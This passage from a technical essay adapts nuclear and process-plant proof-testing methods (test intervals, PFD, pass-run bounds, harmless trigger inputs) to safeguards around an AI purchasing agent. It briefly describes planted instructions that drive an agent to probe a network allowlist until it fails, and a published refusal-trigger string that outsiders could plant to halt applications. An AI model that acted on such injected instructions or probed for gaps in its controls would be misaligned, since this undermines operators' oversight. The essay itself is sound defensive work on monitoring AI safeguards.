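*Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)* (Golay, 2005), a lecture for nuclear engineers, replaces τ with the length of the test plus the average repair time per test. In the lecture's example, a component fails once per 10,000 hours, a test takes 25 hours, and one test in a hundred leads to a 60-hour repair. The best interval is about 716 hours, or one month.

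Because of the square root, an error in λ has only a limited effect on the best interval. If the true λ is three times the assumed one, the best interval for the gateway falls from 2.3 days to 1.3 days. The company would lose little by testing every two days in either case, even though its estimate of the PFD would be wrong by a much larger factor.

Many software tests do not need any of this. For example, testing an allowlist by trying an unlisted address leaves it switched on, so the downtime τ is zero and sets no lower limit on the interval. Pausing the agent during the test also removes the exposure, but the company loses a few minutes of work.

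Human error can matter more than the five minutes. If a tester forgets to end the test mode, the gateway stays open until the next test. Golay says human errors are typically the most important contribution, and also lists other harms, such as wear and damage during an inspection. If the tester forgets once in a hundred tests, the gateway is open for one interval in a hundred, which adds about 0.01 to the average PFD. This is twice the weekly figure from silent failures. Changing the interval doesn't remove it, because shorter intervals shorten each lapse but make lapses more frequent.

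McWilliams and Martz (1981), in *Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals*, modelled such mistakes for standby safety systems in nuclear power plants. Their model covered four kinds of error, including judging a failed system to be good and failing to return a good system to service. Their starting assumption was a 1% chance of each kind. For a system without a failure alarm, the best interval depended most on the error that left the system out of service after the test.

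They also looked at alarms that announce a failure as soon as it happens. An alarm that catches 99% of failures made the best interval roughly four times as long. Runtime monitoring that caught most failures of the agent's gateway would have a similar effect, since only the remaining failures would count toward λ. But the company would have to know what share of failures its monitoring actually catches, which is difficult to find out.

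### What a test costs

*A Note on Optimal Inspection Intervals* (Vaurio, 1994) describes the same trade-off in terms of money, for machines whose failures only an inspection can reveal. Frequent tests cost more, while infrequent tests lead to more downtime and lost production.

Green and Bell itemise the cost of a single test of a plant's protective function. The test takes two people five hours, and the plant is shut down for eight. Labour costs 500 pounds, equipment and transport cost 740 pounds, and lost production costs 80,000 pounds. The total of about 81,200 pounds makes weekly testing too expensive.

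The purchasing agent's tests are far cheaper. Suppose a manual test of the allowlist costs 20 euros in working time, and each unprotected demand costs the company 10,000 euros on average. If c is the cost of a test, L the loss from an unprotected demand and δ (delta) the number of demands a year, the yearly cost is c/T for tests plus δLλT/2 for expected losses. This has the same form as the sum for downtime, so the best interval is √(2c/(λδL)). With two demands a year, the best interval is 23 days, and the total cost is about 630 euros a year. The present three-monthly tests cost 80 euros a year, but expected losses bring the total to about 1,300 euros. If a script runs the test for ten cents, the best interval drops to 1.6 days.

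The cheapest test interval need not be the one that maximizes the safeguard's availability. Barroeta (2005), in *Risk and Economic Estimation of Inspection Policy for Periodically Tested Repairable Components*, compares the two aims using a model that includes the costs of tests, repairs and overhauls and the probability that an unavailable component leads to a loss. *Optimal test interval for a monotone safety system* poses a similar problem for systems with many components. Both approaches need a price for an unprotected demand. A company can estimate one for an unwanted order, but the loss of customer data or an injury is much harder to price. In those cases it makes more sense to set a PFD target, then look for the cheapest schedule that meets it.

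### How often demands come

Process engineers often use the rule of thumb that the test interval should be no more than half the expected time between demands on the safeguard. If a demand is expected every two years, the interval should be no more than one year.

The rule is based on whether the next test or the next demand comes first after the safeguard fails silently. If the test comes first, it reveals the failure, and someone repairs the safeguard before any harm results. If the demand comes first, there is an accident, which reveals the failure. When failures are rare and equally likely at any point in the interval, the chance that the demand comes first is 1 − (1 − e^(−δT))/(δT). This is the exact PFD formula with the demand rate in place of the failure rate.

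If the test interval is half the average time between demands, δT = 0.5, and accidents reveal about 21% of failures while tests reveal the other 79%. If tests are only as frequent as demands, the accident share rises to 37%. If an average of ten demands come between tests, it rises to 90%, and testing is almost pointless.

In process plants the rule is usually easy to meet. Brissaud and Oliveira give typical demand rates of between once in ten years and once in 10,000 years, so a yearly test is at least ten times as frequent as the demands. They therefore leave the effect of demands out of their calculations. The purchasing agent's allowlist, with two demands a year and a test every three months, only just meets the rule.

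The rule sets an upper limit on the test interval, but an interval within that limit can still be far too long because the rule does not account for how often the safeguard fails. If the agent tried a forbidden address only once in ten years, the rule would allow five years between tests. With a failure rate λ of 0.5 a year, the allowlist would then be broken about 63% of the time.

The calculation also depends on whether anyone notices when a failed safeguard lets an accident happen. Barroeta separates components whose failures are discovered the next time the component is needed from those whose failures stay hidden until the next inspection. The agent's payment limit mostly belongs to the first group. If it has failed and the agent spends 30,000 euros on a lathe, the order appears on the bank statement and someone asks about it. The account-number filter belongs to the second group. If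 it has failed and an account number leaves in an email, the supplier gets a slightly odd message and probably says nothing, so the filter keeps missing account numbers until the next test.

Suppose each of these two safeguards faces 100 demands a year and fails silently at a rate of 0.5 a year.

| Test interval | Missed demands a year, payment limit | Missed demands a year, text filter |
|---|---|---|
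| Year | 0.50 | 21 |
| Three months | 0.48 | 6 |
| Week | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Day | 0.06 | 0.07 |

For the payment limit, the first missed demand leads to a repair, so misses can never outnumber failures, which occur once every two years. Moving from yearly to three-monthly tests changes almost nothing, because a real order reveals the fault within days. Tests start to help only when they are about as frequent as the demands. Under the rule of thumb, the company would test every 1.8 days. If that is impractical, it should spend its money on making the limit fail less often.

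The text filter has no such ceiling. Each failure lets through δT/2 messages on average, which is 12.5 with quarterly tests. Moving from yearly to quarterly tests prevents about 15 leaks a year, even though the tests are still far less frequent than the demands. Weekly tests would stop nearly all the leaks, but a manager who applied the rule of thumb here might conclude that testing less often than every other day was useless and leave the filter untested.

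For such a safeguard, the company has to set the interval from the number of misses it is willing to accept. If it accepts m misses a year, the interval is 2m/(λδ). Accepting one leaked account number a year allows a test about every 15 days, while accepting one in ten years requires a test every day and a half. If the agent sends ten times as many messages with account numbers in them, the interval has to be one tenth as long to keep the number of leaks the same, even though the filter's failure rate has not changed.

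## Does the calculation hold for software?

The formula that gave the allowlist a 15-day test interval requires a failure rate. It makes sense to assign one to valves because they corrode, but the allowlist is only a list of addresses and some code that reads it. If software has no failure rate, the interval is meaningless. Most of the literature on this question comes from people who assess software for nuclear reactors and industrial equipment. This section applies their work to AI safeguards by reasoning, without supporting measurements.

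### The objection

The average PFD of λT/2 assumes that failures occur at random and at a constant rate. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) point out in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that software failures are deterministic, meaning that the same sequence of inputs always makes the same program fail. If the code and the conditions stay the same, a payment limit that blocks an order for 5,001 euros today will still block it in ten years, so repeating the test gives the tester no new information.

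The test schedule doesn't affect a fault in the code either. The refund agent's filter misses fifteen-digit card numbers the day after a test just as it did the day before, so its chance of failure stays constant instead of following a sawtooth.

For some kinds of systems, IEC 61508 nevertheless requires engineers to derive a dangerous failure rate from a target PFD and a proof-test interval. Griffiths (2006), in *On proof-test intervals for safety functions implemented in software*, argues that they must first consider what counts as a proof-test interval for a function. He finds several problems with applying the concept to software and describes the difficulties these cause for practitioners who want to derive a SIL.

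According to Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, the standard treats software failures as systematic and sets no explicit reliability figures for software. Its figures apply to whole safety functions, which always include some hardware. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find the lack of software figures odd, because software inherits a reliability requirement from its safety function. They know of very few cases in which anyone adequately demonstrated to assessors that the software met this requirement.

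A book chapter, *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, takes the objection furthest, arguing that code errors add exactly zero to average PFD. Average PFD measures the share of time in which a safeguard is unable to act, but a code error causes a failure at the moment of a demand, which has no duration. By this reasoning, the refund agent's filter could have a perfect average PFD and still miss every American Express number.

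### What changes when the code does not

The same chapter contains a partial reply. It distinguishes software that is ready to act but fails on some demands because of coding errors from software that is unavailable, for example because it has hung. Unavailable software fails on every demand until a diagnostic or proof test reveals the problem and someone resets it, so the time between tests matters as much here as it does for a valve.

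The chapter is about software that hangs or is busy resetting, but an allowlist that someone has switched off also fits the description. Its code was as good on 11 March as on 9 March, but on 11 March it would have let every forbidden connection through. Besides the code, the company depends on the configuration, the credentials, the network paths and the model whose output the safeguard checks, all of which change over time. The chance that a change in one of them has disabled the safeguard therefore grows with the time since the last test.

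The chance that a random demand gets through is U + (1 − U)q, where U is the share of time the safeguard is disabled and q is the share of demands it misses while it is working. With three-monthly tests of the allowlist, U was 0.060. If q is 0.01, this chance is about 0.069. More frequent tests reduce U but not q, so the company needs a different method to reduce q.

### A failure rate made of changes

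A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* doubted that hours of operation are any use for judging software. Hours measure exposure to random failures, he wrote, and he asked what the unit of exposure would be for systematic ones. For a deployed safeguard, the number of changes is a good candidate. If there are N changes a year and each has a probability p of silently disabling the safeguard, then

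λ = pN

Suppose the purchasing company's systems go through 50 changes a year that could affect the allowlist, including gateway updates, edits to the supplier list, new tools for the agent and new network equipment. If one change in a hundred disables the allowlist, λ is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 a year. This is the rate assumed in the earlier calculations, so their results apply here too.

The 1% is a guess. *Human Reliability, Error, and Human Factors in Engineering Maintenance* (2009) cites a study in which people made about 13 errors per 1,000 attempts at tasks such as removing, adjusting and aligning parts. That rate makes 1% look plausible but doesn't confirm it, because many of those errors would not disable a protective device and software changes go wrong in other ways.

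Nuclear engineers have modelled a similar mechanism. A Los Alamos National Laboratory report, *A failure-to-restore unavailability model for periodically performed maintenance*, estimates the fraction of time a component is unavailable because nobody restored it properly after maintenance. The model combines the probabilities of human error with the frequency of checks, and allows for checks that miss the error.

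### Testing after changes

If changes cause the failures, the best time to test is straight after a change. Suppose the company knows about 40 of its 50 changes and runs a full test of the allowlist within an hour of each. Nobody announces the other ten, which might include an update by an outside provider or a bypass by an engineer in a hurry. The three-monthly test continues as before.

The known changes now cause 0.4 failures a year. Each lasts an hour at most, so together they add only 0.00005 to the average PFD. The unannounced changes cause 0.1 failures a year, which are found at the next test of either kind. If the known changes fall at random times, that test comes after about eight days on average.

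| Schedule | Tests a year | Average PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 4 | 0.060 |
| Every 8.3 days | 44 | 0.0057 |
| After each known change, and every three months | 44 | 0.0023 |

With the same number of tests, testing after changes is about two and a half times as good as even spacing. The company can do slightly better by keeping the agent paused after each known change until the test passes, so that those changes cause no exposure.

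The timing of the three-monthly test still matters, because companies often bundle their changes. If all 40 known changes fall in one release week per quarter, and the three-monthly test falls in the same week, an unannounced failure can again last for three months. The average PFD is then about 0.0125. Moving the three-monthly test to midway between releases halves that figure.

Some industrial evidence links failures to recent maintenance. Assetivity's *Managing human error in maintenance* cites a study of coal-fired power stations in which 56% of forced outages came less than a week after a planned or maintenance shutdown. But forced outages are obvious, so this is at best indirect evidence about silent failures.

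The company can plan tests for some failures without estimating their probability. For example, the stop switch's access token expires on a known date, so the company can schedule a test for the day after.

### Where the change model breaks

The weakest part of the model is p. Nobody knows its value, and it surely differs between kinds of change. Suppose five of the company's 50 changes are edits to the gateway's own rules, each with a 5% chance of disabling the allowlist, while the other 45 have a 0.5% chance each. λ is then 0.475, almost the same as before, but the five edits account for more than half of it. A company that can't test after every change should therefore prioritize testing after changes to the safeguard itself.

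Changes also come in clusters. A script that updates ten settings in one evening counts as ten changes, but a mistake in it will probably break all ten settings or none. The model then predicts too many separate failures and misses the risk that several safeguards may fail at the same time.

Demands may also become more frequent just when the safeguard stops working, for instance if a new model writes account numbers in a different format and includes them in more of its messages. Multiplying an average PFD by last year's demand rate would then understate the number of leaks.

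An attacker can keep trying until the allowlist fails, so the timing of a successful attack isn't random. If planted instructions make the agent try a forbidden address every hour, it will get through soon after the failure. More frequent tests shorten each opening, but a short opening may be enough. Pausing the agent after each known change until it passes a test helps more, because then only unannounced changes leave an opening. This cuts the chance of at least one opening in a year from 39% to about 10%.

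### What a run of passes proves

The other quantity, q, is the share of demands that a working safeguard misses. The company can estimate q for the account-number filter by sending many test messages that each contain a dummy number. The chance that the filter catches N of these messages in a row is (1 − q)^N. If q is 1 in 100, the chance of catching 299 in a row is just under 5%, so after 299 straight catches the company can claim with 95% confidence that q is below 1 in 100. To claim with the same confidence that q is below 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995 straight catches.

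N passes without a failure put an upper bound of 1 − α^(1/N) on q, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Bishop and Povyakalo derive this formula and the approximation ln(1/α)/N, which is about 3/N at 95% confidence and 4.6/N at 99%. One test message every three months for five years gives 20 passes if none fail, which shows only that q is below 14% at 95% confidence.

The 95% means a filter with a q of 1 in 100 or worse would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. Sending the same message 299 times does not count, because a deterministic filter gives the same answer each time.

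IEC 61508, as Bishop and Povyakalo report it, attaches five conditions to this method:

- the test demands have the same distribution as the real ones;
- the runs are independent of each other as regards the cause of a failure;
- the tester has an adequate way to detect any failure;
- there are more than 100 tests;
- none of them fails.

Engineers used this method on the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. They ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands, at 99% confidence. Such a system is normally reset after each shutdown, so every run starts from the same state, and the right response to every simulated accident is to shut the reactor down. A pattern filter is almost as easy to test. A script can produce thousands of messages with dummy numbers in them, and the tester knows the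 filter should block every one.

Bishop and Povyakalo extend the method to systems whose parts have to be tested separately. If the stop switch needs a button, a token and a program, the part with the fewest tests sets the bound. With 300 passes for the button and the token but only 30 for the program, the company can claim no better than a 1 in 10 chance of failure for the whole switch.

Two layers that can each block a message on their own give a better bound. If each passes 150 tests, the bound for the pair is about the same as for 300 tests of the complete system. This holds even if the layers share a fault, because tests of either layer could have revealed it.

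For a very simple safeguard, reading the code may justify more confidence than running thousands of tests. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) considers a complex system backed by one so simple that it may contain no design faults. If the complex system fails on a share pA of demands and the simple one has a probability pB of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most pA × pB. Suppose the company's order system lets through 1 in 100 oversized orders, and the bank enforces its own limit with a few lines of code that have a 10% chance of containing a fault. The probability that an oversized order gets past both is then at most 1 in 1,000.

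In practice an assessor is uncertain about both numbers, and the two uncertainties may be correlated, which complicates the multiplication. The result also covers only design faults. The bank's limit still needs its proof test, because even a limit with no design faults stops nothing after someone has switched it off.

### Why the tests have to resemble real demands

Ladkin and Littlewood stress that the first of the five conditions requires the inputs in the tests or the operating history to have the same distribution as the future inputs, meaning identical and not just similar. Their example is software with a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records contain no such combination, because nobody counts maintenance as normal use. If a new customer's system occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, however good the supplier's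 records are.

The customer may not know which conditions matter. Ladkin describes a developer who had tried to avoid making its software depend on GPS signals and assured the assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

Replacing the model behind the agent breaks the condition in the same way. Suppose the account-number filter passed 2,995 tests before the company switched to the model that puts spaces in the numbers. The tests were sound, but they covered demands that no longer occur.

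New users can have the same effect. Suppose the company opens the agent to its Austrian subsidiary, and one in twenty messages with an account number now contains an Austrian one. Austrian account numbers begin with AT instead of DE, so the filter misses them. The filter's q is now at least 5%, fifty times the bound the company was relying on. After a change like this, the company has to restart its count of passes from zero, using test messages that reflect the change.

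*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes how engineers drew the demands for the reactor tests in two steps. They first picked a type of accident, such as a pipe break, according to how often each type was expected, then picked details such as the size and location of the break. For the filter, the company could first pick a type of message, such as a short email or a long contract, then pick the country, the spacing and the position of the account number. It would take the proportions from recent messages.

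Estimating q is harder for the allowlist, because the agent tries a forbidden address only twice a year. Those are far too few cases to show what such attempts look like, so any estimate depends on which attempts the tester thinks of. If the attempts come from an attacker, the statistics give no protection. A filter that misses one message format in a thousand has an excellent q, but an attacker who finds that format can use it every time.

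Learned systems face the same difficulty. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, require training data that represent the environment in which the system will work, including its changes. They also consider relying on a record of failure-free operation, which for SIL 1 would need to cover 3 million hours, or about 340 years for a single system. They observe that this many hours are hard to accumulate in practice, and conclude that assessors have to analyse the model itself.

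### How many tests after a failure?

Suppose the filter misses the hundredth test message. The company repairs the pattern and has to decide how many passes to require now. If it treats the repaired filter as new and restarts the 299-message test after every failure, it will eventually get a pass even if the filter still misses exactly 1 in 100 messages, because such a filter passes the test one time in twenty.

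Littlewood and Wright worked on this problem for a reactor protection system, where the target was a PFD below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. Their Bayesian calculation, which assumes at the start that every value of the PFD is equally likely, requires 4,602 demands without a failure. The classical calculation requires 4,603. After one failure the total has to reach 6,635, and after two, 8,402.

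An earlier failure makes the next test longer. If the system fails on demand 1,000, it has to pass another 5,635 after the repair. If it fails on the last demand of the first test, it needs only another 2,033, because the long run of successes before the failure still counts. Littlewood and Wright were uneasy about this because they wanted every failure to make the next test harder.

They therefore also tried a different target, a 99% chance that the system would get through the next 46 demands without a failure. They chose 46 so that the first test would be the same length as before.

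| Failures so far | Total demands for a PFD below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands for a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |

Under the new target, each failure requires slightly more than one additional full test, however late the failure occurs. Littlewood and Wright prefer this target for safety-critical systems because a prediction about the next demands allows for the possibility of a much higher PFD. Being 99% sure that the PFD is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, with no limit on how much higher.

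For the filter, the same methods give totals of 473 and about 600 messages after one failure. If the filter missed the hundredth message, it would have to catch another 373 or another 500. Since a script sends the messages, the company may as well choose the stricter rule. A pass rule can also allow a few misses from the start, but the test must then be longer.

Neither rule gives credit for the repair, since nobody knows how much the fault contributed to q. Both also depend on the repair doing no harm. Littlewood and Wright concede that a bad repair could introduce a new and much worse fault, and that their model doesn't cover this. For instance, a pattern rewritten to catch numbers with spaces might stop matching numbers without them. The company should therefore repeat the old test messages as well as draw new ones.

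### Estimating λ when nothing has failed

Operators usually have even less evidence for estimating λ. Suppose the allowlist has passed every test for two years. Littlewood and Wright's bound for continuously running software also applies here. If no failure occurs in a time t, the failure rate is below ln(1/α)/t. At 95% confidence this is 3/t, so two years without a failure show only that λ is below 1.5 a year. To show that it is below the assumed 0.5, the company would need six years without a failure.

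If we assume that all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after t years without a failure is 1/t, or 0.5 a year after two years. That rate gave the 15-day test interval for a target PFD of 0.01, while the upper bound of 1.5 a year requires a test every five days. When a scripted test costs ten cents, the company can afford to run it every five days.

A single failure doesn't establish the failure rate either. The company launched its agent in January and found the open network on 1 June, so it has seen one failure in about five months. The 90% confidence interval for the rate runs from one failure in eight years to eleven a year. If λ were 0.5, as the company assumed, the chance of at least one failure in the first five months would be 19%, so either the company had some bad luck or its assumption was too optimistic.

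Pooling test results from similar safeguards provides evidence faster. Ten allowlists that each pass every test for two years provide 20 years of combined experience, which lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.15 a year. This works only if the allowlists fail independently, which is doubtful if all ten receive their settings from the same server.

Counting changes instead of years is often more useful. If the company has tested the allowlist after each of 100 changes and found it working every time, p is below 3% with 95% confidence. At 50 changes a year, this bounds λ at 1.5 a year, the same as two years without a failure. But if the company plans to make twice as many changes next year, the bound doubles to 3 a year, and the test interval should be half as long.

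## What must a test exercise, and how is it run on a live system?

At ten cents a run, the purchasing company can afford to test its allowlist every few days, but frequent tests are of little use if the script checks the wrong thing. A good test sends a demand through the safeguard by the same route as a real one, then checks what comes out. The procedure described here adapts proof-testing practice from process plants. The evidence from AI systems is product documentation and published scripts, which explain how particular tools behave but not how many failures such tests find.

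### A test of the network allowlist from start to finish

After finding its network open on 1 June, the company tests the allowlist again on 1 September. It has rented a web server outside its network, at an address that is not on the allowlist. The server only records the requests it receives.

The tester notifies the staff who use the agent, pauses its order queue and opens a temporary login to the container where the agent runs. Before changing anything else, she records the as-found state: the time, the gateway's software version, a copy of the current rules and any active bypasses.

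She then makes two requests that should succeed. She opens a page on the test server from her phone, over the mobile network, and sees the request appear in the server's log. She also opens an approved supplier's website from the agent's container. If the server were down or the container had lost its connection, a forbidden request would fail even with a broken allowlist, and the allowlist would seem to pass the test.

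A script on the code-review site CodeFactor sets up the network block for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and makes a similar pair of checks. It tries a forbidden address and stops with an error if the connection succeeds, then tries GitHub, which the rules allow, and reports an error if the connection fails. In one user's setup, described on the Japanese site Zenn, the script runs only once, after the container is created. That makes it an acceptance test, although a scheduler could run the same two checks every day.

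The tester then sends the forbidden request from the agent's container, using the agent's user account and network settings. The request is for a test-server page named after a random code, and it contains no company data, so it would do no harm if it got through. She repeats it with the server's IP address instead of its name, and again on a different port, because a gateway may treat these requests differently.

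Each attempt times out on her screen, but a timeout isn't enough for a pass, so she also searches the test server's log for the code and finds nothing. She checks the log because her screen can't reliably show whether data reached the server. E2B's *Internet access*, the documentation of a service that runs isolated environments for AI agents, explains that the service's firewall has to accept a connection before it can judge the destination, so a program inside can see an open connection even though no data reach the forbidden address. The opposite error is more dangerous. If a firewall let requests out and dropped only the replies, the tester would see a timeout after the data had already left.

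The gateway should also have raised an alert. The tester phones the engineer on duty to ask what arrived, since a log entry doesn't show that anyone received the alert. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests*, an article about protective functions in process plants, includes alarms, resets and bypasses in the test. If the PFD calculation relies on a diagnostic to catch some failures, the test should also cover that diagnostic's alarm.

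Finally, the tester closes her login and restarts the order queue. A colleague who took no part in the test compares the live rules with the approved ones, checks that no bypass is active and watches a real order go through. He also starts a scheduled job that sends one more forbidden request from the container, and checks the test server to confirm that the request did not arrive. They record the results as the as-left state.

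If the code had appeared in the server's log, the tester would have kept the agent paused and saved the as-found record before anyone worked on the gateway.

### What determines coverage

Plant engineers list the ways each part can fail dangerously, a step they call failure mode and effects analysis, then write test steps that would reveal those failures. A test's coverage depends on how often each type of failure happens, as well as on how many types the test would reveal. Suppose the company's test reveals nine of the ten types of failure on its list. If the tenth, a new tool that bypasses the gateway, accounts for half of all failures, coverage is only 50%.

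Reading the configuration file is quicker than sending a request, but it is only a partial test, because the gateway may not follow the rules in the file. On E2B, if an allowlist contains a domain name, the service by default also allows all traffic to 8.8.8.8, Google's public name server, so that programs can look up addresses. This permission doesn't appear in the allowlist, and adding the address to the deny list doesn't remove it, although a separate setting does. An update can also replace the rules of a running environment, and an empty update clears them all, but the file from the day of the launch wouldn't show either change.

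Calling the account-number filter by itself is also a partial test, like the refund agent's four automated tests. The filter would still return "blocked" if live messages no longer passed through it, or if the agent's software did not act on the result.

Both partial tests can still reveal problems that the forbidden request can't. The tester tries only one of millions of forbidden servers. If somebody had added a stranger's server to the allowlist, her request would still fail as it should, but comparing the live list with the approved one would show the extra line. Control Global recommends comparing a plant's safety program with its latest backup and reviewing the change records, because undocumented changes accumulate in software over time. The company should run the partial tests as well as the forbidden request.

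The test conditions also matter. Most plants test their shutdown valves during a shutdown, with no pressure difference across the valve, which Control Global describes as the least demanding condition. Testing a filter with one short email at six in the morning is similarly undemanding. The filter may respond well within its two-second limit in that test and still time out on a long contract at noon.

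Bell and Main (2012), in *Proof Testing … the Challenges*, warn that a system may miss its target PFD if its designers assumed a perfect test and its operators run an imperfect one. It therefore helps to write down what each test leaves out. For the purchasing agent, the list might look like this:

| Safeguard | Stimulus | Where to observe the effect | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network allowlist | Request with a random code from the agent's container to the company's own unlisted server | Log of that server; phone of the engineer on duty | Other unlisted addresses, other types of connection, searches that run on the model provider's computers |
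| Payment limit | Order for 5,001 euros to a dummy supplier, by the agent's usual route | Dummy supplier's inbox; payment records | Other shops and currencies, several smaller orders that add up to more than the limit |
| Account-number filter | Email with a dummy account number to a test mailbox outside the company | Test mailbox | Other number formats, attachments, long messages, heavy load |
| Stop switch | Press of the real button while the agent works on a harmless task | Output of the task; order system's response to the old credentials | Many tasks at once, failure of the identity service, jobs already handed to outside services |

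If the limit on orders is 5,000 euros, a test order for 5,001 euros would reveal that a manager had raised it to 40,000. An order for a million euros would not, because the raised limit would also block it. A second test order for 4,999 euros, which should go through, is also useful because a system that rejects every order would pass the first test.

### Harmless trigger inputs

A tester needs an input that the safeguard treats as dangerous but that does no damage if the safeguard has failed. Antivirus software has had a shared one since the early 1990s, a 68-character text called the EICAR test file after the European antivirus institute that publishes it. Most scanners react to the file as if it were a virus, but when run as a program, it only displays a message with its own name. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office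 dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

According to *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), a paper from AMTSO, the industry's testing standards body, the test file was originally meant to let customers check whether their scanner was working. A helpdesk worker could read the characters out over the telephone for the customer to type into a file. A reaction shows that a scanner is installed and running, but not that its settings are right or that it can detect any real virus.

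How the file is delivered affects what the test covers. EICAR also offers the file in a zip archive, and in an archive nested inside another, to show how deep a scanner looks. AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* is a web page that starts downloading the file when opened, as a malicious page would. The scanner's response can vary too. Kaspersky's *EICAR test file and its modifications* explains that the company's scanner treats the standard file as an infection it cannot remove, so the user has to add one of several prefixes to see how the scanner handles other results.

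Malware can also use a published test trigger to disguise itself. The original definition of the EICAR test file covered any file that began with the 68 characters. The worm Bat/Bwg.a@MM began with those characters, followed by its own code, and many products reported it as the harmless test file. In 2003 EICAR and the antivirus companies tightened the definition so that only blank characters may follow the text and the file may not exceed 128 characters.

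At least one AI provider has documented something similar. In 2025 Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a string that made the Claude models' interface return a refusal every time. Normally such a refusal comes from a learned classifier that stops an answer partway through. The string tested the ordinary code in the customer's application, which has to detect the refusal and clear the conversation before continuing. If the purchasing agent's software failed to detect the refusal, it might send a supplier half an email. The string did not test whether the classifier could recognise a dangerous request, just as the EICAR file does not test whether antivirus software can recognise real viruses.

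Anthropic has since removed the string from the page. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, reports that the string no longer worked by May 2026, and that outsiders could previously have planted it to halt applications. The page now warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it.

The company doesn't need a provider's string to test its own four safeguards. It can make up an account number in the right format that belongs to no account, and run its own forbidden server. The safeguard should have no special rule for the trigger. If a filter has a separate rule for the dummy number, blocking that number doesn't show that the filter would detect a real account number by its format.

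### Testing without the model

In the September test, the tester sent the forbidden request herself, without using the AI model. This works because a fixed safeguard is outside the model. The gateway compares the requested address with a list, regardless of which program wrote the request.

If the tester instead asked the agent to visit the forbidden server, the model might refuse, misunderstand her or visit a different page. Nothing would reach the server, and she would not know whether the gateway had blocked anything. A broken allowlist could go unnoticed for years if the model behaved well. A script sends the same request every time, so when the result changes, something around the model must have changed.

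A script that starts at the gateway leaves out the software between the model and the gateway, which turns the model's answers into orders, messages and web requests. The company can test that software too by replacing the model with a program that returns prepared answers. Docs.rs' *llmposter 0.4.6* documents one such program, an open-source server that imitates the interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini. It can return requests to use a tool, as well as refusals in each provider's format. The company could have it request an order for 5,001 euros and check that the order passes through all the usual software until the payment limit blocks it.

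Prepared answers are less realistic because they look the way the tester expects them to. If they contain account numbers without spaces, the test will keep passing after the company switches to the model that adds spaces.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, shows that software can fail badly when its inputs come from a new source. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) recounts that the rocket's guidance software came from the Ariane 4, which had different requirements. During the flight, a number became too large for the format the software had to convert it to. The guidance computer and its identical backup both shut down, and the rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight. The investigators recommended testing the complete system with realistic input data and as much real equipment as possible.

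For the filter, realistic input means text written by the model now in use. After each change of model, the company can run the new one in a copy of the system with no outside connection and have it write a few hundred supplier emails containing dummy account numbers. The regular tests then use these emails as their prepared messages. The model influences what the emails look like, but it cannot affect the result on the day of the test.

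### Failures that tests do not reach

HSE lists five reasons why tests in chemical plants miss some failures. Each has a counterpart in software. The examples and remedies in this table are suggestions for the purchasing agent and do not come from HSE's guidance.

| Reason in a plant | Counterpart for the purchasing agent | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test would destroy the component | The stop switch has an emergency code that works only once | Use one code from a larger set, then replace it |
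| The usual test is impossible while the plant is running | Pressing the stop button interrupts orders | Test outside working hours, or on a second copy of the agent |
| The test would expose workers to another hazard | A real account number would leak if the filter had failed | Use a dummy number and the company's own mailbox |
| Nobody can test the failure directly | The company can't make an outside filter provider have an outage | Cut the connection to the filter and see whether a test message still goes out |
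| The method doesn't reveal every type of failure | One layer blocks the request before it reaches the next | Test each layer separately |

The fourth row is easier to test in software than in a plant, where an engineer can't easily corrode a valve temporarily. A programmer can delay the filter's answer to one test message by three seconds. If the message still goes out, the filter is fail-open. This test would have found the faulty error handling that let the ninety-page contract through.

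The last row matters most when a company adds layers. Suppose it has installed the extra firewall on the agent's own machine. The firewall now stops a forbidden request from the container before it reaches the gateway. The test server receives nothing, so the test passes even if the gateway has been open for months. The tester could switch off the firewall for a minute to test the gateway, but she might forget to switch it back on. It is safer to send the request from a second machine on the same network, provided that the gateway applies the same rules to both machines.

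Tests will still miss some failures. Control Global advises compensating for those the operator knows about, for example through a different design, regular replacement or indirect evidence. The company could rebuild the gateway from its approved configuration every month. This would remove some faults that tests had missed, but the tester should record the as-found result first.

### Partial tests

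When a full test is too disruptive, an operator can test part of a safeguard more often. The standard example is partial valve stroking, in which a technician or a control unit moves an open shutdown valve by 10 to 20% of its travel and then returns it, while the plant keeps running. This shows that the valve hasn't seized, but not whether it would close completely or whether it would leak once closed.

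HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* calculates the benefit with made-up failure rates. The valve fails 0.016 times a year. Partial stroking would reveal two of the causes, a valve that sticks open and a solenoid that fails to release the air, which together account for 0.009 failures a year. It would miss a valve that doesn't close fully or leaks (0.001 a year) and all other, unknown failures (0.006 a year). The plant shuts down for a full test only every four years.

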